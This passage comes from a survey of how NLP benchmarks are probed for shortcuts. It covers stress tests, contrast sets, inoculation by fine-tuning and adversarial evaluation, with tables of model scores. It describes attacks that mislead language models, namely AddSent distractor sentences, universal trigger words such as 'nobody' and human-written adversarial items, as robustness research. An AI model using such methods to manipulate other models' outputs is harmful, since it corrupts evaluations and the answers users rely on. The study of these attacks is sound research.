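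To test the first rule, McKenna and colleagues asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown, without showing it a premise. They then paired the hypothesis with a random premise about the same people or things. For example, "George Bush is a politician from Texas" follows from his having been governor of Texas, but not from his having resided there. With random premises, the models wrongly answered "entailment" about twice as often when they had judged the hypothesis true as when they had not. About 10% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis, which is too few to explain most of the difference unless they were concentrated among the true hypotheses.

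McKenna and colleagues found more direct evidence by replacing the names with random well-known ones. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the entailment still holds if Helsinki replaces India and Granny Smith apples replace rice. After such substitutions, the share of true entailments that GPT-3.5 identified fell from 92% to 55%. The share fell from 68% to 54% for LLaMA and from 76% to 52% for PaLM. Instructing the models to ignore prior knowledge changed little.

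McKenna and colleagues also split the original items by whether the first rule gave the right label. On their scoring scale, guessing gets 0 and perfect performance gets 100.

| Model | Rule right | Rule wrong | Rule right, names replaced by placeholders | Rule wrong, names replaced by placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
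| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

Using placeholders such as "location X" shrank the gap for every model, so a good part of it probably came from recalled facts rather than harder items. GPT-3.5 still had a 48-point gap, which recalled facts may not explain. The gap was also smaller on RTE-1, an older NLI dataset, where PaLM lost only 4 points. Splitting the items by the word-frequency rule produced gaps of about 10 points on the main dataset.

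All three models date from 2023 or earlier and did little better than chance without worked examples in the prompt, so these figures may not hold for current models. Repeating the random-premise and substituted-name tests on newer models would show whether those models have the same heuristics.

### Heuristics that nobody has stated

A probe can only find a heuristic that a researcher has already thought of. BERT's rule about passives was discovered because McCoy and colleagues happened to leave out the right templates. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, observe that people often discover such heuristics by chance or intuition, and propose looking for them in a model's internal workings instead. They concede that current methods are often unreliable, since changing one internal feature can affect several behaviors and may affect similar inputs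 differently.

Templates also limit what researchers can learn from a probe about ordinary text. "The senators paid in the office danced" is grammatical, but few people would write it, and readers often misunderstand sentences of this kind. A model that fails on it may still handle more common constructions, and a model that has learned the templates may fail on everyday sentences with the same structure. Niven and Kao's balanced test set for ARCT is closer to ordinary text because it reuses claims and warrants that people wrote.

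## Stress tests and minimally edited items

Stress tests are built around a phenomenon, such as negation, antonyms or numbers, rather than a suspected shortcut. They can reveal failures that nobody predicted, but these are harder to explain than failures on a probe like HANS, because a low score could come from a shortcut, a missing ability or the unusual wording of the items.

### Six tests from one error analysis

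Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "stress test" to NLI research in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. They first read a sample of 100 MNLI items that one of the best models of the time had mislabelled, and sorted them by likely cause. The model had apparently judged 29% of them by word overlap, answering "entailment" when the two sentences shared many words and "neutral" when they shared few. Negation words accounted for 13% of the errors, missing world knowledge for 12%, antonyms for 5% and numbers for 4%. Long premises and faulty grammar or spelling accounted for 3% each. They found no cause for 26%.

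They then used software to generate a large test for each of six causes. The table shows how six models trained on MNLI scored on ordinary items and on each test.

| Test | Example | Mean accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI items | – | 70.5 | 63.5–74.2 |
| Antonyms | "I love the Cinderella story" / "I hate the Cinderella story" | 16.2 | 6.3–36.4 |
| Numbers | "Tim has 350 pounds of cement" / "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement" | 28.7 | 21.2–31.3 |
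| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | 53.3 | 47.2–58.3 |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 47.2 | 39.5–52.4 |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | 52.8 | 48.0–63.7 |
| Spelling | "the" becomes "teh" | 61.6 | 51.1–68.3 |

For the antonym test, software replaced one word of an MNLI sentence with its antonym. For the numbers test, it took sentences from algebra problems and changed a number or put "more than" or "less than" in front of it. The next three tests add phrases that are always true, so the correct label stays the same. Naik and colleagues report label checks for four of the tests. Annotators confirmed 85–91% of those labels, so wrong labels explain only a small part of the low scores.

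The name of a stress test can be misleading about what it measures. The six models' accuracy fell by about 23 points on the negation test, but it also fell by 17 points when the added phrase was "and true is true", which contains no negation. Naik and colleagues found that the models wrongly answered "neutral" more often on the negation test than on ordinary items. They did not wrongly answer "contradiction" more often, as one would expect if they treated "not" as a cue for contradiction. The added words do not occur in the premise, so they lower the overlap between the sentences, and the models apparently tended to answer "neutral" when overlap was low.

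The antonym scores need similar caution because the test probably measures reliance on word overlap at least as much as knowledge of antonyms. Every item is a contradiction whose two sentences differ by a single word, and about 86% of the models' errors were "entailment", the answer a model relying on word overlap would give. The simpler models averaged 67% on ordinary MNLI items that involve antonyms, though those items may contain other cues.

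### Replacing a single word

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, tried to make a test easier than SNLI. They took premises from SNLI's training data and replaced one word to make each hypothesis. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar", which is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same event. All the replacement words also occur in SNLI's training data. They estimated human accuracy at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI.

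| System | SNLI | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7 | 51.9 |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0 | 62.2 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 65.6 |
| KIM (ESIM with word relations from WordNet, a lexical database) | 88.6 | 83.5 |
| Rule that only looks up the two words in WordNet | – | 85.8 |

Of the 8,193 pairs, 7,164 are contradictions. A program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%, more than any system in the table, so only low scores on this test are informative. Glockner and colleagues recommend using it only alongside the original SNLI test.

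ESIM's accuracy depended heavily on which words had changed. It got 96% of the color items right, but only 21% of those with ordinals, such as "fifth" and "16th", and 3% of those with planets. Its accuracy was 40% when the original word and its replacement had never appeared on opposite sides of a contradiction in the training data, and 91% when they had done so five to nine times.

ESIM would have failed on colors too if it had simply predicted "entailment" whenever most of the words matched. It had therefore learned that certain pairs of words exclude each other, and it probably fell back on overlap for the pairs it had not learned. Its 99.7% accuracy on synonyms fits this explanation, because "entailment" is the correct label there whether or not a model has learned the synonym.

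### Checklists of simple skills

Developers of ordinary software test each function separately with simple inputs. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied this idea to language models with CheckList, a method and a program for writing tests. The user goes through a list of skills, such as negation, word order and the order of events, and writes up to three kinds of test for each:

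- A *minimum functionality test* consists of very simple items with known answers, such as the passage "Jacob is shorter than Kimberly" with the question "Who is taller?"
- An *invariance test* makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as a typing error in the question.
- A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, if a model has judged two questions about England's population to be duplicates, replacing "England" with "Turkey" in one of them should make it judge them to be different.

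Invariance and directional tests compare a model's answers before and after a change to the input, so they also work on unlabeled text.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested a large BERT model that scored 93.2 F1 on SQuAD.

| What changes or what the item requires | Kind of test | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant sentence added to the passage | Invariance | 9.8% |
| Two adjacent letters swapped in the question | Invariance | 11.6% |
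| Telling who does something from whom it happens to | Minimum functionality | 60.8% |
| Opposites ("shorter" and "taller") | Minimum functionality | 67.3% |
| Negation in the passage | Minimum functionality | 67.5% |
| Order of events ("before", "last") | Minimum functionality | 82.9% |
| Working out whom "he" or "she" refers to | Minimum functionality | 100% |
| Negation in the question | Minimum functionality | 100% |

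Unlike these failure rates, one further comparison shows why BERT failed. Given a passage like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who is a doctor, BERT wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When the man was the doctor, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" instead of "doctor", it wrongly chose the man 4.0% of the time when the woman was the secretary, and wrongly chose the woman 60.5% of the time when the man was. The grammar and the negation are the same in all four versions, so the differences must come from the names and the profession. BERT was using gender as a cue, which it may have learned from its general training text rather than from SQuAD.

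A list of skills also helps people think of tests. In a study with 18 participants, those who wrote tests without help for two hours found an average of 2.2 serious failures in a model that detects duplicate questions. Those given the list averaged 5.5, and those also given CheckList's templates averaged 6.2.

### Contrast sets and consistency

CheckList's short template sentences look quite different from SQuAD's Wikipedia passages. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed a test that stays closer to the original data. Experts, preferably the people who made the dataset, take items from its test set and edit them slightly so that the correct answer changes. In DROP, for example, they changed "shortest" to "longest" in a question or reversed the order of two events. Most of an item's wording stays the same, including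 many of its cues, so a model that relies on those cues will tend to repeat its old answer. Unlike in adversarial evaluation, the experts do not look at a model's answers while they edit.

An item and its edited versions form a contrast set. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every item in it right:

consistency = (sets with every item right) / (all sets)

Suppose a model is tested on ten sets of five items each, and it makes exactly one mistake in each of eight sets and none in the other two. Its accuracy is 84%, because it gets 42 of the 50 items right, but its consistency is only 20%, because it gets every item right in only two of the ten sets.

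Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets. These are the results for three reading-comprehension datasets and for IMDb, a set of film reviews that a model labels as positive or negative.

| Dataset | Original test | Edited items | Consistency | Edited items per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | 1.5 |
| Quoref (F1) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 1.7 |
| BoolQ | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 | 4.8 |
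| IMDb | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 1 |

A model has more chances to fail on a larger set, so consistency is not comparable across datasets with sets of different sizes.

IMDb is the easiest case to interpret because each set has one original review and one edited review with the opposite label. BERT got 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the edited reviews wrong, and it got at least one review wrong in 22.2% of the sets. The first two figures add up to 22.0%, so BERT hardly ever got both reviews in a set wrong, assuming its score on the originals also holds for those the experts chose to edit. In nearly all the sets with an error, it must then have given both reviews the same label, as a model would if it ignored the edit. These error rates do not show which words BERT relied on instead.

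Models could score lower on edited items because those items are harder. To check this, Gardner and colleagues themselves answered at least 100 original and 100 edited items for each of four datasets. They describe human performance on the two as comparable, which is true of IMDb, where their score fell by 0.4 points, but not of Quoref, where it fell by 6.8. The model's score on Quoref fell by 15.1 points, so harder items could explain almost half of that drop. With so few items, the human drop on Quoref could also be due to chance.

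The workers who wrote DROP's questions usually asked about events in the order in which the passage reports them. On edited DROP items, the model scored 47.3 F1 where the experts had reordered events and 67.5 F1 where they had added a reasoning step. This gap is consistent with the model relying on event order, although the two kinds of item may also differ in difficulty.

### Edits that cancel an event

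Experts need one to three minutes for most edits. In *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020) used software to generate both the passages and the edits. The passages are reports of fictional football matches, each with a question such as "Who scored the farthest goal?" In one report, Naomi Daniel scores from 26 metres and Amanda Collins from 23. The edit adds a few words so that Daniel no longer scores, which makes Collins the answer. The six types of edit include "almost curled in", "couldn't curl in" and "was prevented from curling in". Schlegel and colleagues had found hardly any such wording in their sample of 300 benchmark items, so models had little opportunity to learn it.

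Football reports are unfamiliar to a model trained on Wikipedia passages, and it might fail on them for that reason alone. Schlegel and colleagues therefore made a third version of each report, which leaves out Daniel's sentence altogether. The correct answer is again Collins, but finding it does not require understanding "almost". They then calculated

DICE = (reports answered correctly in all three versions) / (reports answered correctly in the original and the shortened version)

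Suppose a model answers both the original and the shortened version correctly for 600 of 1,000 reports, and the edited version correctly for 150 of those 600. Its DICE score is 25%. The score excludes the other 400 reports because the model may have failed on them for reasons unrelated to the edit.

Schlegel and colleagues tested models covering 12 architectures and four training datasets. All of them performed poorly on the edited reports, though larger language models did better. A model that picks the name next to the largest distance would answer the original and shortened versions correctly but always fail on the edited one, scoring 0%. But a model that skips any sentence with extra words before the verb would score 100%, because every edit in the test cancels the goal. A fourth version with a harmless addition, such as "calmly curled in", would expose that shortcut. Schlegel and colleagues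 acknowledge that a high score does not prove comprehension.

### Sub-questions and supporting sentences

Researchers can check the steps of a multi-step question without changing the passage. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer…*, split each of 1,000 HotpotQA questions into two sub-questions. One question asks what year Guns N' Roses promoted a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York detective. The first sub-question asks for the film (*End of Days*), and the second asks what year the band promoted *End of Days* (1999). One system answered "1999" to the full question but named *True Lies* as the film.

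The next table covers only the questions that each of three systems answered correctly in full, counting near matches as correct.

| Result on the sub-questions | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 51% | 62% | 61% |
| Only the first wrong | 23% | 22% | 25% |
| Only the second wrong | 17% | 11% | 9% |
| Both wrong | 9% | 5% | 5% |

Tang and colleagues conclude that the systems find answers by matching nearby words instead of working through the steps. The second row supports this conclusion, because those systems found the year but could not identify the film. The third row doesn't support it. The second sub-question has the same answer as the full question and also names the film, so it should be easier. A system that fails on it is probably reacting to the form of the question, which is shorter than the compound questions it was trained on. Some of the failures in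 the other rows may have the same cause.

Another check is to have the model identify its evidence. In *SCOP*, Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2025) asked four language models from 2024 for an answer and the sentences that support it. They had first removed questions that language models could answer without the document, which were over 90% of the 37,023 candidates. When one sentence was enough, the models answered correctly but cited the wrong sentence on 2–5% of questions. When several sentences were needed, the rates of correct answers with wrong evidence were 12.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), 18.3% (GPT-4o), 19.7% (Llama 3.1 70B) and 22.5% (Qwen2 72B).

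Xiao and colleagues suspect that the models take shortcuts when they cannot find all the evidence. But a model's list had to match the reference list exactly, so a single extra sentence counted as an error. For some questions, software produced the reference list, and three reviewers unanimously accepted only 81% of the items they checked. The sentences a model lists are also not necessarily the ones it used. All four models are old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

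### Inoculation

A model trained on MNLI has probably never seen a hypothesis that ends in "and false is not true". If it fails on such items, it may be unable to handle them, or its training data may merely have lacked similar examples. To tell these apart, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, take a model trained on the original dataset, train it a little more on up to 1,000 items from the stress test, and score it again on both the original test and the stress test. The purpose is to diagnose the failure, not to improve the model. They distinguish three outcomes.

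| Outcome of the extra training | Interpretation by Liu and colleagues | Tests with this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The stress-test score rises to about the level of the original score, which holds | The original training data lacked such items | Word overlap, negation |
| Neither score changes | The model has a weakness that a few examples cannot fix | Spelling, length mismatch |
| The original score falls | The two datasets conflict, for example because one has a cue that the other lacks | Numbers |

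Training ESIM on just 100 extra items, less than 0.03% of the number in MNLI, closed over 90% of the performance gap on the word-overlap and negation tests. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model did poorly on these tests because of easily fixed omissions in MNLI, not because it was unable to capture meaning.

ESIM closed the entire gap on the numbers test after training on 100 sentence pairs, which is suspicious because that is too few to learn arithmetic from. Liu and colleagues found that three rules label 82% of the test correctly without using the numbers. The rules only check which of the two sentences, if either, contains "more than" or "less than". If neither does, for example, the answer is "contradiction". These patterns are artifacts of the software that generated the items, and ESIM could learn them instead of arithmetic.

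*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) describes fine-tuning two models on a small number of examples from a version of SQuAD with a misleading sentence added to each passage. This closed about 60% of the gap between their scores on the original and altered tests, but the models got worse on ordinary SQuAD. The added sentence always came last, so the models had probably learned to ignore the end of the passage. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports the same pattern for inference from tables, where fine-tuning RoBERTa on 100 to 300 altered items improved its accuracy on difficult altered items and lowered it on the original tests.

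An unchanged score is also ambiguous. A thousand items may be too few for a model to learn what the test requires, or the model may have had little to regain. ESIM, for example, had lost only 2.5 points on the length test.

### Learning the test instead of the phenomenon

Even when inoculation succeeds, the model may have learned only the style of the test. Naik and colleagues had already found this when they retrained a simple neural network on MNLI items with "and false is not true" added. Its accuracy on such items rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, close to its score on ordinary items. When they changed the phrase to "green is not red", it scored 49.0%. The network had learned to disregard only the first phrase, whereas a person who could disregard that phrase would also disregard the second.

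Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, based a method on this objection. They inoculated a BERT model trained on MNLI with one kind of item, then tested it on items that involve the same phenomenon but differ in one controlled respect, such as sentence structure or the range of the numbers.

One test of how models handle numbers used generated pairs such as "My marriage lasted more than 7 years" and "My marriage lasted more than 2 years". BERT initially got 39.8% of the pairs right. After training on 10,000 items with numbers from 2 to 999, it seemed to have learned the task, although its accuracy on MNLI fell by up to 6.5 points. By Liu and colleagues' standard, the original failure would mostly reflect a gap in MNLI.

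Rozen and colleagues trained BERT only on numbers from 30 to 49. It did well on new sentences with numbers in that range, but its accuracy stayed below 70% on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299, even after 20,000 training items. The numbers from 30 to 49 form only 400 ordered pairs, so each pair would occur about 50 times in 20,000 items. BERT could therefore have memorized which number in each pair is larger, as Rozen and colleagues suspect.

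The other phenomenon was the alternation between "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". Before inoculation, BERT labelled almost all the entailed pairs correctly but only 2% of the contradictions, which again fits reliance on word overlap. But some of those contradictions are debatable. One pairs a promise to lend Italy some land with a promise to "lend Italy", which counts as a contradiction only if Italy is the thing being lent. After training on up to 4,000 items, BERT got about 90% of the contradictions right. It generalized to verbs that were not in the training items, but only partly from simple sentences to complex ones.

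Rozen and colleagues show that training on 20 different numbers is not enough to teach BERT to compare numbers in general. This is a narrower claim than their conclusion that BERT has an inherent weakness with numbers. When they trained BERT on 100,000 items with numbers from 2 to 999, it became nearly perfect within that range. Testing that version on numbers above 999 would show whether it had learned to compare numbers or had memorized more of them.

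## Adversarial evaluation

Unlike a stress test, adversarial evaluation uses items chosen because models fail on them. Researchers alter an item until a model gets it wrong, or discard the items it gets right. This can uncover weaknesses that nobody listed in advance, but part of the resulting low score comes from how the items were selected.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, set out the method for SQuAD. An adversary *A* is a procedure that takes a passage *p*, a question *q*, its answer *a* and sometimes the model *f*, and returns an altered item. The model's adversarial score is its average over *n* altered items:

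Adv(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ *v*(*A*(*p*, *q*, *a*, *f*), *f*)

Here *v* is the F1 score of the model's answer. The result is meaningful only if a person still accepts the recorded answer as correct and the altered item stays close to the original.

### A misleading sentence at the end of the passage

Jia and Liang's main adversary, AddSent, adds a sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. It has four steps:

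1. Software changes the question's meaning. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. It picks a false answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list with 26 types. Here the false answer is "Central Park".
3. About 50 grammar rules turn the new question and the false answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
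4. Five crowd workers each correct the sentence, and three others reject versions that are ungrammatical or that conflict with the correct answer.

AddSent then tries each approved version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. AddOneSent adds one approved version at random without querying the model, so it is closer to a test for reliance on word matching. AddAny adds ten words from the question and a list of common words, without regard to grammar, and repeatedly swaps them to lower the model's expected score. AddCommon does the same with common words only.

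The table gives F1 scores on 1,000 SQuAD questions for two neural networks, each also tested as an ensemble (several copies with combined predictions).

| Test | Match-LSTM | Match-LSTM ensemble | BiDAF | BiDAF ensemble | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 | 92.6 |
| AddOneSent | 39.0 | 41.8 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 89.2 |
| AddSent | 27.3 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 34.2 | 79.5 |
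| AddCommon | 38.9 | 51.0 | 41.7 | 52.6 | – |
| AddAny | 7.6 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 2.7 | – |

Jia and Liang also ran AddSent on twelve models they had not used while developing it. Across all sixteen models, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. The same models average 46.6 on AddOneSent, so about 10 points of the 39-point drop come from choosing the worst sentence for each model.

Most of the drop in people's scores on AddSent comes from scoring them on the worst of up to five attempts, since answering a question more times gives them more chances to make a mistake. On AddOneSent, people lost only 3.4 points, compared with about 29 for the models.

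### What the errors say about word matching

When AddSent changed a correct answer from one of the four main models, the new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people. The added sentences were mostly valid distractors, since Jia and Liang read 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures and found only one in which the added sentence could be read as answering the question.

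The models were evidently matching words. Of the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly after the adversarial sentence was added, 41.5% shared a run of four words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. The added sentence was also less likely to mislead the models when the question was short, because replacing one word of a short question reduces its resemblance to the added sentence more than replacing one word of a long question does.

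But matching the question's words is only part of the explanation, because AddCommon does not draw on the question and still lowered the four models' scores by about 30 points on average. The effect of AddAny's word strings also depends heavily on which model they were built against. Those built against the single BiDAF model cut its score to 4.8, but the other three models scored between 46 and 61 on them. AddSent's sentences lowered all four models' scores by similar amounts, so they are better evidence of a shared weakness.

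A drop on AddSent shows that a model is brittle to one kind of change, the addition of a competing sentence worded like the question. It does not show which cue produced the correct answers on the original items. Suppose a model scores every sentence of the passage for how well it answers the question and picks the highest. It will pick the added sentence if that sentence scores higher, but the right sentence's score may have come from shared words, the type of answer or something closer to meaning. Finding out which would require altering the original sentence, for example by rewording it to share fewer words with the question. The AddSent score of 36.4 is not a corrected SQuAD score either, because few ordinary passages contain a near-copy of the question with a false answer in it.

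When Jia and Liang trained BiDAF on the original data plus uncorrected AddSent sentences, its AddSent score rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the misleading sentence to the start of the passage and used different false answers. On this version, the retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 for a BiDAF trained only on the original data. The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual false answers. Because they changed the position and the answers together, the result does not show how much each habit contributed.

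The same caution applies to high AddSent scores since then. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) reports that a 110-million-parameter version of ELECTRA reached 89.9% exact match on AddSent, close to its 90.7% on SQuAD, using methods that included training on adversarial data. BiDAF had also seemed to recover nearly as fully, but its score fell again when the distracting sentence was moved to a different position in the passage.

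Larger models that answer from a prompt were also vulnerable to distractors. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) tested models with fake paragraphs that offer an alternative chain of reasoning to a wrong answer. GPT-4's F1 fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two such paragraphs and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four. The test used only 250 questions in total, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

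### Rewording the question

AddSent exposes models that fail to detect a change in meaning. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for the opposite fault, where a model changes its answer even though the meaning has stayed the same. They translated questions into other languages and back, and kept the paraphrases that changed a model's answer. They then searched for simple rules behind these paraphrases and counted how many correct answers each rule turned into wrong ones.

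| Change to a SQuAD question | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|
| "?" becomes "??" | 3% |
| "What is" becomes "What's" | 2% |
| "What was" becomes "So what was" | 2% |
| "What did" becomes "And what did" | 2% |
| "What resource" becomes "Which resource" | 1% |

The model answered "1,230 km" when asked how long the Rhine is, but "more than 1,050,000" when the same question ended with two question marks instead of one. The extra question mark does not change the meaning of the question, so the change in the answer is clearly an error.

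The effects are small, and they may overstate the loss of accuracy because Ribeiro and colleagues did not subtract wrong answers that became right. They are also weak evidence of a spurious correlation. A second question mark could be a cue only if it co-occurred with particular answers in the training data, and nothing suggests that it does. A gap in the training data is often the simpler explanation. For example, changing "What" to "Which" made 3.9% of a visual question-answering model's correct answers wrong, and none of the model's training questions began with "Which".

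### Single words that change a model's answer

Adversarial search on SNLI found cues that were already known. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for words that change a model's answer when placed in front of any hypothesis. Adding "nobody" reduced ESIM's accuracy on entailed pairs from 89.5% to 0.03%. The decomposable attention model, which ignores word order, labeled 99.4% of these altered pairs "contradiction". The words also changed the answers of a third model that was not used in the search.

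"Nobody" is an awkward example because putting it in front of a sentence arguably changes the meaning. Wallace and colleagues got stronger evidence by reversing the procedure. Without any search, they took the words with the highest pointwise mutual information with contradiction and added them to entailed hypotheses. "Tv" cut the decomposable attention model's accuracy to 1.5%, and "naked" cut it to 3.8%. Adding "tv" does not make a hypothesis contradict its premise, so the model must have been responding to the word's association with the contradiction label.

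This supports the claim that the models use these cues, but it provides little evidence of how much the cues inflate their scores, because even "nobody" is rare in SNLI.

The search mostly failed to find words that changed the models' predictions from other labels to "entailment". On contradiction pairs, the best words lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average, depending on the model. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models rely on word overlap to predict entailment, and no fixed word can increase overlap for every pair. This explanation fits the results on HANS.

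One attack on SQuAD placed a short string of words containing a false answer in front of each passage. For "where" questions, BiDAF chose the planted answer "new york" 46.7% of the time, and replacing it with "los angeles" in the same string worked slightly better. Some of the surrounding words often appear near real answers, such as "because" for "why" questions. But strings made only from such words worked little better than the false answer alone, so simple word associations do not explain the effect.

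Wallace and colleagues attribute part of the attack's success to models matching the answer to the question word. When they cut every question down to "who", "when" or "where", BiDAF chose the planted answer every time. However, a bare "where?" has no correct answer, and any place would fit. The result therefore shows that BiDAF recognizes the type of answer, but not how much it relies on type when it has the full question.

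### Adversarial NLI: people writing against a model

Researchers can also ask people to write new items while a model answers them, instead of altering existing ones. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, built the ANLI dataset this way. A crowd worker received a short passage and a target label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit. The worker then saw the probability the model gave to each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.

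When the model was wrong, two other people checked the item without the model. If they disagreed, a third decided. Items were dropped if the writer and the checkers could not be reconciled. The development and test sets contain only confirmed errors. In one item, a news story describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The story entails the hypothesis that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, but the model answered "neutral".

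After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new data and started again.

| Round | Model in the loop | Source of the passages | Attempts that produced a confirmed error | Mean tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models, also trained on round 1 | Wikipedia | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models, also trained on rounds 1 and 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others | 8.6% | 6.4 |

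The error rate in the third round was 6.9% on Wikipedia passages alone. The models had become harder to fool, but untrained writers could still fool them.

The next table shows accuracy on each round's test set, where random guessing gets 33%. All the models also trained on SNLI and MNLI, and those in the last three rows trained on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, as well.

| Model and additional training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
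|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| RoBERTa, none | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa, FEVER and round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 90.9 |
| RoBERTa, FEVER and all rounds | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |
| The same, hypotheses only | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 60.2 |

BERT's score of zero in the first round is expected, since the test consists of examples it got wrong. RoBERTa's scores in the later rounds are below 33% for the same reason. They are above zero because Nie and colleagues switched at random between several copies of the model while the workers were writing.

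A hypothesis-only model trained on ANLI as well as SNLI and MNLI scored well above chance in every round of ANLI. In rounds 2 and 3, it came within three points of the model that was also given the passages, a difference that could be due to chance with about 1,000 test items per round. Nie and colleagues describe hypothesis-only models as performing poorly on ANLI, but that is true only of the one trained on SNLI and MNLI alone. It scored between 29% and 33%, so the cues in those datasets don't help on ANLI.

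ANLI has spurious cues of its own. Nie and colleagues suggest that annotators may still use more negation when they write contradictions. Selecting examples could also create cues, as it does with the word "no" in the Hard subset of SNLI.

### Reading comprehension with three models in the loop

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) studied what happens to adversarially collected data when a stronger model becomes available. Crowd workers wrote questions about SQuAD passages and marked the answers, and a question counted only if the model's answer had little overlap with the worker's. Bartolo and colleagues did this separately with BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, collecting 12,000 questions against each. For the validation and test sets, they kept a question only if at least one of three other people gave the same answer as its writer.

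The original models had no exact matches on their own test questions, by design. Copies retrained on the same data, with only different random starting values and a different order of training items, had exact-match scores of 11.6% (BiDAF), 18.9% (BERT) and 16.1% (RoBERTa). Some of the original failures were therefore due to chance in a single training run.

Replacing the model with a stronger one had a much larger effect, as these F1 scores show.

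| Model and training data | SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, SQuAD | 70.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| BERT, SQuAD | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| RoBERTa, SQuAD | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| BERT, all four sets | 87.2 | 71.0 | 62.2 | 54.2 |
| RoBERTa, all four sets | 86.9 | 74.1 | 65.1 | 52.7 |
| People | – | 78.5 | 76.9 | 73.7 |

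RoBERTa scored 64.3 on the questions written against BiDAF without having seen any adversarial questions, and 74.1, close to the human score, after training on all the data. Bartolo and colleagues accept that a test built against a weak model can go out of date. The BiDAF questions stayed useful for longer as training data. On the questions written against RoBERTa, RoBERTa scored 39.9 after training on the BiDAF questions and 41.0 after training on the RoBERTa questions.

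The adversarial questions also repeat less of the passage. The longest run of words shared with the passage averages 3.0 in SQuAD, 2.2 in the questions written against BiDAF and 2.0 in those written against RoBERTa. Workers may have discovered that matching words helped the model, but their instructions also told them to avoid words from the paragraph, which could account for most of the difference.

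### Current scores on Adversarial NLI

Progress on ANLI was slow at first. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that every smaller version of the model performed at chance. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that no Llama 3.1 or Mistral base model exceeded 70% on the third round, even with worked examples in the prompt.

In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured the following accuracies on unaltered items, before they removed any nouns.

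| Model | ANLI, average of three rounds | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2 | 88.9 |
| GPT-4o | 71.4 | 81.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6 | 80.7 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6 | 89.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7 | 74.2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6 | 67.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4 | 88.8 |

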